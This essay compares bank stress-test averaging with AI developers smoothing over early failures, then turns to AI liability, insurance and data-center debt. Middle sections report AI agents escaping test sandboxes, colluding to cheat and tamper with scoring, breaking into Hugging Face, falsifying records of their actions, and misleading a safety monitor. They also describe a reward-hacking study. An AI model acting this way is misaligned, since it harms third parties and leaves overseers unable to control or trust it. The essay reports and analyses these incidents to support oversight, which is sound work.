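Juan Matias De Lucchi, in the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), argues that the averaging matters less than what the test leaves out. The projected fall in banks' capital ratios shrank from 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026. He attributes this to higher projected income, helped by high interest rates, rather than to smaller projected losses. But until a bank has to sell, its capital ratio doesn't fully reflect its losses from high rates on the bonds and fixed-rate loans it already owns. The scenario also assumes that interest rates fall in a recession, so it doesn't cover a recession in which inflation keeps them high.

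While projected losses are shrinking, averaging makes the requirement slightly stricter than the latest test alone would. De Lucchi worries that if a future test starts to capture the danger from high rates and projected losses grow, the requirement will rise later than the measured risk. He is right about the delay, but after a single jump in projected losses it lasts only until the next test. A test scenario that leaves out a danger for many years could do more harm than one year of averaging, and De Lucchi also calls the test the central problem.

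Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that the Federal Reserve left the buffers unchanged for now after the June test, which showed the smallest fall in capital since 2020. Barr had voted against this freeze in February because he wanted requirements to reflect banks' current risks. The freeze probably kept the average requirement a little higher than the new test would have. Even so, large banks then announced record payments to shareholders.

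### Noise or a real warning?

Investors can still see a bad result under averaging if the Federal Reserve continues to publish each year's test. In the example, they would see the 6% in year 2, and supervisors could press the bank to act. But the requirement to hold the extra 1.5 points would not take effect until a year later, and in the meantime the bank could pay that money to its shareholders.

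The size of the reduction in swings gives some evidence about what the averaging removes. Under the new method, the change in a bank's averaged result from one year to the next is half the change in its test results over two years:

change in the average = (this year's result − the result two years ago) / 2

If test results vary randomly around a fixed level, they typically change no more over two years than over one, so averaging the latest two halves the yearly change. If they rise by 1 point every year, they change by 2 points over two years, so averaging doesn't reduce the yearly change. The average also rises by 1 point a year and stays half a point below the latest result.

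The proposal estimated the effect on stress capital buffers between 2020 and 2024. For the eight American banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system, the average yearly change fell from 0.37 to 0.21 percentage points, close to the halving that pure noise would produce. For the other large banks tested every year, it fell only from 1.02 to 0.89 points, which looks more like the effect of lasting changes in risk. This difference is only suggestive, because the data cover few years and dividends and the 2.5% minimum also affect the buffers. The overall reduction was 17%. The Federal Reserve now expects a much larger reduction, of half, but that figure also reflects other changes to the test.

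Researchers could run each year's bank data through one fixed scenario and one fixed set of models, so that any change in the results would come from the banks. They could then compare banks that have the same two-year average but different latest results, such as 3% followed by 6% and 6% followed by 3%. If the first group later suffered larger loan losses, the latest test contained a warning that averaging diluted. If the two groups had similar losses, averaging probably removed little except noise.

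If the warning proved real, the Federal Reserve could apply increases at once and average only the decreases. None of the five alternatives in its proposal did this, and one did the reverse, phasing in increases and applying decreases immediately. The Federal Reserve rejected that one partly because it would have lowered the average buffer from 3.88% to 3.73%. Applying increases at once would give banks less time to raise capital, so some might cut lending. But the bank in the earlier example would have to hold 6% in year 2, when its tested risk had just doubled.

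## What follows for smoothing over early failures of AI systems

When the Federal Reserve averages a bank's stress test results over two years, anyone can still read the latest result, but the bank has more time to act on it. AI developers face similar choices when a system has a minor failure. They can correct the cause, repair the damage, make the failure less visible or keep quiet about it. People call all of these "smoothing over", but the financial evidence gives much better reasons to object to some than to others.

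### Four meanings of smoothing over

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to tidy its files, and the agent sometimes deletes files it should have kept. The developer can prevent this by finding out why the agent misreads its instructions and correcting the cause. The developer can also limit the harm by keeping backups, and report the deletions to its customers. Blocking the delete command would remove the symptom, but the agent would still misread its instructions and might start overwriting files instead. Finally, the developer can conceal the failure by restoring the files without telling customers, or play it down by blaming the user.

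| What the developer does | A similar case in finance | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents the failure | Lower outside risk in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model | Leverage rose, but total volatility at its worst still fell |
| Limits the harm and reports it | The American stress test of 2009, backed by public money | Banks' weaknesses became public without a run |
| Removes the symptom and leaves the cause | Insured deposits at insolvent savings and loan associations | Depositors stayed, and some owners gambled with their money |
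| Conceals the failure or plays it down | Japanese banks' loans to insolvent companies | Hidden losses grew, and healthy competitors suffered |

The financial cases are therefore a good argument against concealing failures and against repairs that treat only the symptom, but they give little reason to object to preventing failures or limiting their harm. Whether an action limits harm or only treats a symptom can depend on the circumstances. An emergency loan to a sound bank in a panic limits the harm, while the same loan to an insolvent bank only stops the run. Restoring a customer's files is also harmless in itself, but it treats only the symptom if nobody then looks for the cause. Developers have less reason to look if somebody else pays for the damage, so liability and insurance are important.

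### Access as leverage, visible incidents as volatility

In the analogy with finance, leverage corresponds to the freedom and access that people give AI systems, including how many tasks the systems do, what they are allowed to change, and how long they run before anyone checks. Volatility corresponds to visible incidents, and tail risk to the chance of a rare, severe failure. Access makes a mistake more damaging, just as leverage magnifies a loss. For example, an agent that misreads an instruction can do more harm if it can reach every computer in the company.

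The bank in the risk-limit example raised its leverage because its rule was based only on everyday volatility. A firm would make the same mistake if it decided how much to use an AI system by counting only visible failures. Suppose a firm accepts 100 visible failures a day. These happen once per 10,000 tasks, so it runs 1 million tasks a day. Severe failures happen once per 10 million tasks, or once every 10 days. The developer then issues a patch that halves the rate of visible failures, and the firm doubles its use.

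| | Tasks per day | Visible failures per day | Time between severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 1 million | 100 | 10 days |
| Patch halves only the visible rate, use doubles | 2 million | 100 | 5 days |
| Patch halves both rates, use doubles | 2 million | 100 | 10 days |
| Patch halves both rates, use stays the same | 1 million | 50 | 20 days |

The firm can't tell the second row from the third by counting visible failures. It benefits in both by getting twice as much work done, but in the second row severe failures come twice as often. In general, severe failures become more frequent if use grows by a larger factor than their rate per task falls. If the firm had raised its use by only half after the patch that didn't change the rate of severe failures per task, severe failures would have come about every 6.7 days.

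Whether a patch reduces both small and severe failures depends on whether they have the same cause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing the task. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed this kind of cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organizations' systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. Fixing training tasks that reward cheating could therefore reduce both minor and severe failures. But training can also remove a sign of misbehavior without removing the misbehavior. Anthropic tries not to train on a model's written reasoning partly because doing so may teach the model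 to hide its real reasoning.

The example also assumes, with less evidence, that the firm expands its use because visible failures have become rarer. Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that "exposure was growing faster than our defenses", but it attributed this to more capable models, new infrastructure and much wider use of agents by its own staff. If use would have doubled anyway, the patch didn't cause the extra severe failures, although the firm still has to deal with them.

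### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, investigated the agents' behavior. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

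A few days earlier, OpenAI had repaired a crash caused by its agents without addressing their tendency to cheat and to recruit one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been leaving each other messages on a shared internal service since May. One team noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access late that month, but the people who later had to respond did not know about the board or understand its importance. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed login credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. OpenAI resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

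Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after agents first got unauthorized internet access, and the company connected the two events the next day. It disclosed its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. On 26 August OpenAI published a full technical report and called the incident a "warning shot".

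The law did not require OpenAI to disclose any of this. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. When it does apply, the developer has to tell a state office, not the public.

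METR and Redwood took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned. But their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation or its planned remedies. A reader who commented on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets. The complaint is reasonable, since METR and Redwood could describe what the agents did but could not judge whether OpenAI's remedies would prevent a recurrence.

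### Anthropic's change of mind about its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some runs and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

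Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in its attack and changed the evidence it saw. The model kept attacking when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. A company that accepted the first explanation might have cut off internet access without changing the model's behavior.

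Anthropic could not find a single root cause. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models misbehaved about 30% of the time. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation, including permission for employees to share confidential information.

### Did the companies slow down?

Both companies slowed some of their research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also delayed an upcoming model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the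 first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI has since released a model under the Astra name. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks and had resumed most of its training by the end of August.

There is less evidence that people cut back on using AI systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for customers continued during the pause. In its August posts, OpenAI did not say how many tasks its agents did, or how much access they had, before and after the incident. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's exposure to a severe failure fell.

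OpenAI did make some uses of its models more expensive. It now monitors all training and tests that give software tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the break-in. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power this work needs, so OpenAI could do about a sixth less of it with the same amount of computing power. The patch in the illustration had the opposite effect, because it encouraged the firm to do more.

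Anthropic's slowdown began before any of these incidents became public. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because faulty tasks were appearing faster than staff could fix them. It flagged over 10% of the tasks and reinstated them only once they were fixed. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This shows that a company can act on small warnings. But the security effort largely overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners, much as the New York clearing house left out most of the trust companies before the panic of 1907.

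The slowdowns may not last. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees either company will take enough time in future. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February 2026. Like a central bank that has promised not to rescue anyone, a developer that has promised to stop may find the promise hard to keep when the time comes, especially if its competitors continue.

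### The debate over warning shots

In discussions of AI risk, a "warning shot" is a failure that does limited harm but shows that a much worse one could happen. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) notes that many researchers expect harmful incidents or near-misses to be necessary before strict and costly safeguards become politically possible. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a forum post, argues that institutions tend to respond to shocks and not to forecasts alone. It cites the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Less than a year after its launch, Congress passed a law that put billions of dollars into American education.

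The reaction to the Hugging Face break-in gave this view some support. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. Neither the letter nor the bill is binding, however. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that most people accept an obvious danger only once it has happened, which at least gives society a few extra chances. It adds that this probably would not work with an AI much more intelligent than people, because such a system would try to avoid giving a warning.

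Other people dismissed the break-in. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes readers who called it a marketing stunt, said that software has no intentions, or thought the models had merely imitated hacker stories in their training data. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that OpenAI lost control of its models for days and that they attacked another company. Whether the models had intentions makes little difference to the company whose data they copied. A stunt also seems unlikely, since the incident led OpenAI to stop valuable training.

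The limited damage also reassured some people. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* compares them to a patient with early-stage cancer who decides it can't be serious because the first symptom is a mild cough. A small first loss is weak evidence about how large later ones could be, as the owner of the Smooth portfolio found in year ten.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, examines why earlier incidents got so little attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. Anthropic did not issue a dedicated alert, and the details came from lesser-known security firms. An escape by another Claude model appeared deep in a 244-page document. By contrast, OpenAI announced its incident prominently, and within two weeks 15 state attorneys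 general and the leaders of a House subcommittee had written to the company. The essay suggests that the difference was partly presentation. If so, a company can play down a failure it discloses by reporting it where few people will read about it.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that a warning shot works only if it comes early enough, happens suddenly, shocks and surprises people, and clearly involves AI. It must also turn people against further AI development, and somebody must have a workable policy ready. After considering several possible disasters, the post concludes that no warning shot may ever get an adequate response. A pandemic that someone caused with AI's help might be hard to trace to AI, for instance, and a cyberattack might persuade governments to buy more AI for defense. Part of the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in followed this pattern. Within days, the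 chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to share open AI tools for security. Similarly, Sputnik led the United States to speed up its research.

These conditions set a high standard, because the post starts from the view that, with current knowledge, building AI smarter than all humans would kill everyone. By that standard, better monitoring and a two-week pause are far from enough. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller could count the same changes as a partial success.

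*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is similarly pessimistic, expecting even a large and fairly clear shock to produce a minimal response or one that backfires. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a forum post, argues that people won't recognize a failure as a warning unless they understand in advance what it would mean. It also objects to hoping for disasters at all. In another forum discussion, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, one contributor thinks that catching an AI in an extremely harmful act would be an adequate warning, but that occasionally finding insecure code it had written probably would not. If this is right, leaving ordinary small failures unfixed would do little to persuade policymakers.

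### Limits of the analogy

The AI evidence consists of very few cases. Danielsson and colleagues had about 110 crisis episodes and still got imprecise estimates of how calm affects the risk of a crisis. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests that one partner built with the same kind of setup mistake, so they provide less evidence than four unrelated failures would. We also know only about incidents that companies looked for, found and disclosed, so other developers' systems may have had incidents too.

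AI systems change much faster than banks do. The banks that did badly in both 1998 and 2007–08 had kept similar habits for nine years, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. The old model's clean record is then weak evidence of how the new one will behave, especially if the new one is more capable. A bad record may also become outdated, as the fall from 80% to about 30% in Anthropic's simulation suggests.

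There is no agreed measure of exposure to AI failures comparable to leverage in finance. A thousand agents that can only read files may be less dangerous than one agent that can change every password, and it isn't obvious how to combine the number of tasks with the level of access. Counting incidents is difficult too. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its proposed rules on ten very different cases, including an agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer for rejecting its work and a campaign to feed propaganda into AI training data. The rules call for an alert about the agent and escalation of the propaganda campaign, but a simple count would treat the two as equal.

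AI systems can also interfere with the record of their own failures, which a bank's assets can't do, although bankers can hide losses. Greenblatt reports that agents had deliberately falsified some of the output in more than 7% of the records from the Hugging Face incident, although the falsifications the investigators saw were all easy to notice. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the attack was only simulated.

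Finally, some AI failures might be irreversible. In the earlier break-even calculation, stopping small crises was far harder to justify if the large crisis ended output permanently. Losing a useful warning could do much more harm with AI than in finance. But because such a disaster would be irreversible, nobody can find out how likely it is by waiting for one to happen.

### Learning without waiting for harm

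A critic of smoothing over could argue that the break-in was useful, because it changed OpenAI's practices when the signs its staff had seen in May did not. The harm probably did help get people's attention. But it fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, and much of the information was available earlier. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke in. That claim may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight, but the company had already been using similar monitoring elsewhere.

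The financial evidence also favors exposing weaknesses deliberately over letting failures happen so that people learn from them. Banks drew unreliable lessons from small crises, but in Japan after 2002 and in the American stress test of 2009, the authorities pressed banks to reveal their weaknesses and limited the damage from disclosure.

Disclosure has already helped uncover other AI failures. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar incidents, and Anthropic found a months-old case while preparing for METR's review. But a company can acknowledge a failure without explaining it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) studied 48 AI incidents that had drawn a response from the people or organizations allegedly responsible, and it counted any public acknowledgment as a response, even one that didn't explain the cause. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and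 investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants investigators to find out what drove the misbehavior and how training and use produced it, and would prefer that independent researchers do this or at least review the work.

AI developers have one advantage over bank supervisors, who can't rerun 1998 with a different rescue. Developers can restart a model from the middle of an incident, change one piece of evidence and see what the model does, as Anthropic did. They can also train a model badly on purpose and test it in a simulation where it can't harm anyone.

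This would help the firm in the patch example, which needs to know whether the patch halved the rate of severe failures before it doubles its use of the system. If the firm waits 60 days while running 1 million tasks a day, it should expect 6 severe failures if the patch reduced only the visible rate, and 3 if it reduced both. But even if the patch left the severe rate unchanged, the firm would have about a 15% chance of seeing 3 or fewer, so it might still reach the wrong conclusion after two months of real harm. Simulations are faster and safer, but they may also mislead. In Anthropic's tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about what they would do in a real one.

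## Who pays when AI systems or AI companies fail

How much a developer spends on testing a system depends partly on who would bear the losses from a severe failure. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test but still had to deal with the break-in. Lenders and pension savers face a different kind of loss if an AI company borrows heavily and then can't find enough customers. The moral hazard argument applies to both kinds of loss, but either can occur without the other, so they need separate remedies.

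### A disaster larger than the company

Suppose an AI developer is worth $50 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its systems cause a disaster that costs other people $1 trillion. A precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance. Courts can order the developer to pay for all the harm, but they can't collect more than it has.

| | Cost of a disaster | Average yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution | Gain |
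|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people, if nobody compensates them | $1,000 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| The developer, if courts take everything it has | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |

The precaution would prevent five times as much harm as it costs, but it saves the developer only a quarter of its cost. A developer that considers only its own money will refuse it, even if nobody expects a bailout. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because it can't pay what a court might order. Its owners are in much the same position as the owners of the bank with equity of 2, except that the victims bear the loss instead of a deposit insurer.

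Expecting government help can make companies careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls this "charity hazard" and treats it separately from judgment-proofness. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks market forces do more to prevent small failures and accidents involving a company's own product than catastrophes that harm outsiders. An AI disaster would also damage the whole industry's reputation, and each developer has reason to consider only its own share of that damage. This reasoning leaves out conscience and fear, which may make some executives more careful than financial incentives alone would.

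### Punitive damages for smaller harms

American courts usually make a company pay for an accident only if the victim can prove negligence, and they limit punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages to make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that indicates a much larger risk, the court would charge the developer for both. In a forum post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also calls for strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove negligence.

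In the example, the developer could never pay $950 billion of the disaster's cost. At a 1% chance of disaster each year, this unpaid part averages $9.5 billion a year. If smaller incidents with the same cause happen in one year out of five, punitive damages of 9.5/0.2 = $47.5 billion per incident would make the developer pay that $9.5 billion a year on average. If the precaution halves the chance of both kinds of failure, it then saves the developer $5 billion a year, the same as the gain to everyone else, so the developer buys it.

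The method works best when fairly frequent smaller incidents would precede a disaster. If they happened only one year in ten, the damages would have to be $95 billion, which the developer couldn't pay either. Weil's more recent framework, as described in a Harvard College (2026) talk notice, also requires developers to carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous, which would raise the amount a court could collect.

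Another objection is that developers might prevent the smaller incidents without reducing the larger danger, like the developer whose patch reduced only visible failures. In the example, halving only the smaller incidents would save the developer $4.75 billion a year in punitive damages without making a disaster any less likely. Weil acknowledges this problem in the discussion of the forum post and replies that damages should depend heavily on how closely the risk of disaster correlates with the particular harm in court. Developers would then pay little extra for a harm they could prevent without reducing the larger risk.

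This reply depends on judges and juries making difficult estimates. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects those estimates to be erratic and to leave out much of the available information. He also thinks that suitable smaller harms may be hard to find, and that using punitive damages in this new way might violate the constitutional right to due process. Developers might even find good lawyers a better investment than safety. Courts could get better evidence from experiments in which researchers restart a model during an incident, but they would still have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

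Weil says most of his critics doubt either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that politicians would adopt his proposals. Others accept the danger but want a smaller role for the courts. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see lawsuits mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024) answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers create risks for other people.

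### The government as insurer of last resort

Trout instead proposes charging developers in advance. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join a government program that covers disasters too large for private insurers. The developer would pay a fee for each training run, based on the expected harm. In the example, an accurate fee, treated as a yearly charge, would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it.

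Developers know the most about the risk but have a reason to understate it. To estimate it, Trout would survey developers and independent experts together, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an estimate and also predicts what others will answer. The method rewards people whose answers turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the group to choose "a 1% risk" and 20% do, those who chose it earn a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to be honest. The program could ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee, and punish developers that coordinate their answers.

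The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that favors projects with many backers. Under the standard version, a project that gets $1 million from each of four developers ends up with $16 million in total, while a project that gets $4 million from one developer receives no match. Safety research helps every developer, so without matching, each would leave the others to pay for it.

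The table compares what the developer would save each year under the different rules. It ignores ordinary compensation for the smaller incidents.

| | Precaution halves both kinds of failure | Precaution halves only smaller incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $0.25 billion | 0 |
| Punitive damages of $47.5 billion per incident | $5 billion | $4.75 billion |
| Accurate fee in advance | $5 billion | 0 |
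| Reduction in average harm from disasters | $5 billion | 0 |

The fee does best here only because the table assumes it is accurate. Experts may also lower their estimates after a few quiet years, as lenders do in Bhattacharya and colleagues' model. A developer worth $50 billion couldn't pay $10 billion a year for long, so an estimate far too high could stop a useful project. Trout acknowledges that the survey and the matching formula need more testing. The promise to pay is worthless if a disaster destroys the government too, but the fee could still influence the developer beforehand.

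### What nuclear power shows about layered insurance

The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear power plants. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, nuclear companies together cover about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. An accident costing $20 billion would cost the government about $6.5 billion. The paper credits this arrangement with drawing private insurers into the market and earning the government a modest profit.

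Making companies pay for each other's accidents gives them a reason to watch each other. This might suit AI, where a few developers understand one another's work better than most regulators do. Trout (2025) recommends that the major developers jointly own a specialized insurer for catastrophes, and that the law require them to buy its coverage. The insurer could inspect developers, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. But he also describes insurers that underpriced coverage to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information.

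Regulators set the nuclear fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so an operator couldn't lower its fee by running the plant more carefully. A fee based only on the computing power used to train an AI model would have the same weakness. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and developers could disagree about what counts as an AI incident. A nuclear accident also happens at a known plant, whereas copies of a model may run in thousands of places.

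*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a government that promises help in advance can demand security measures, openness and premiums in return. That seems better than an unwritten guarantee, for which developers pay nothing.

### California's suit and the draft federal law

California's AI safety law did not cover the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. When the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it relied on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

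California wants a court to order OpenAI to pay civil penalties, change its practices and give up any profits from the practices the state considers risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

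Taking away profits could change a developer's incentives before a disaster happens. If the developer in the example saved $1 billion by skipping the precaution and had to hand it all over, it would gain nothing. But if the state catches only one such case in four, skipping the precaution still pays on average unless the state adds large penalties.

Lawsuits may also discourage companies from admitting failures. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state cites this admission and complains that OpenAI withheld details of incidents. A rival might conclude that it is safer to keep fewer records. A legal duty to report incidents, with penalties for hiding them, would reduce that temptation.

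Three members of Congress from both parties have proposed such a duty. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a SAFE AI Act with incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would help a company that, like Hugging Face, never agreed to any terms with the developer. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

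Liability alone would not solve the problem in the first table, because a developer worth $50 billion still couldn't pay $1 trillion. The draft's other powers matter more in such cases. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies use or release them, and the commerce secretary could block a release.

Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties also want criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models. In Europe, legislators are again debating the gaps left by the withdrawal of a planned AI Liability Directive, as Jahangir (2026) discusses with a member of the European Parliament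 in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

### Who holds the data-center debt

A developer's lenders can lose money even if its systems never hurt anyone. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) of California puts this year's investment in AI at nearly $1 trillion. Large technology companies used to pay for data centers out of their profits but increasingly borrow. Smaller companies borrow against computer chips, buildings and rent they expect to receive. The lenders include banks, insurers, pension funds and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies.

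Much of this lending goes through special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to own a particular project. Suppose a vehicle builds a data center, borrowing 80% of the cost, and rents it to an AI company. The debt belongs to the vehicle, so the AI company can look lightly indebted even though the lenders depend on its rent. Senator Elizabeth Warren has pointed to a similar imbalance between CoreWeave, a data-center company that borrowed heavily to serve OpenAI, and OpenAI itself, which had comparatively little debt.

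Minsky's categories help show where such a loan could go wrong. Suppose the vehicle pays 8% interest on the 80 it borrowed, or 6.4 a year, earns 12 a year in rent after running costs, and must repay the 80 after five years. By then it will have saved at most 28, so it needs a new loan of 52. Minsky would have called this speculative finance. If newer chips have cut the data center's value to 20, nobody is likely to lend 52 against it. If rent after running costs falls below 6.4, the vehicle can't even pay the interest and becomes a Ponzi borrower. These figures are illustrative, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the real debt resembles this loan.

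The losses could reach people who never chose to invest in AI. In *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, Dayen (2026) explains that private credit companies own a lot of AI-related debt. Many of their parent firms also own life insurers, which he says end up holding bad loans. If a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders' claims, so part of a rescue could happen without a vote in Congress. That part would mainly protect policyholders and would have much the same benefits and drawbacks as deposit insurance.

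### The argument over a federal "backstop"

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" for data-center financing. After an outcry, she said OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that she had meant government and business both had a part in building industrial capacity. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised there would be no federal bailout and said that if one company failed, others would take its place (Gill, *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*).

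OpenAI had already asked for other kinds of help. In a March 2025 letter cited by the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026), it recommended tax credits, loans and other support for businesses building AI infrastructure. In October 2025 it asked the government to extend a semiconductor tax credit to more of the AI supply chain.

A tax credit and a guarantee create different incentives because the credit makes building cheaper whether or not the project succeeds, while the guarantee pays only if it fails, like a put option. Suppose a loan of 100 has a 5% chance of default each year, and the lender would lose 60 in a default. The lender needs 3 a year in extra interest to cover the expected loss. With a full federal guarantee, the borrower doesn't have to pay that extra interest, but taxpayers take on the expected loss. The lender also has less reason to check whether the data center will find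 tenants.

Opposition to a bailout comes from both parties. Schiff wants Congress to declare now that taxpayers won't rescue AI companies or their investors, and he plans to introduce a resolution, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). On the right, Horowitz warns in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (2026) that Washington is drifting back to the "too big to fail" thinking of 2008. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, calls the boom a dangerous speculative bubble and urges policymakers to prepare to resist demands for rescue.

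The case for some support comes from earlier crises. If private credit funds and insurers all had to sell similar assets at once, the fire sale could hurt companies unconnected to AI. The Revolving Door Project, which opposes a bailout, cites a 2026 report in which the rating agency Fitch calls an AI market correction a major short-term risk to financial markets. Lending to solvent institutions in such a panic would follow Bagehot's rule. A government might also need to keep an AI service running for a while if hospitals or public agencies depended on it. Neither step requires saving the developer's shareholders or would justify guaranteeing its debts today.

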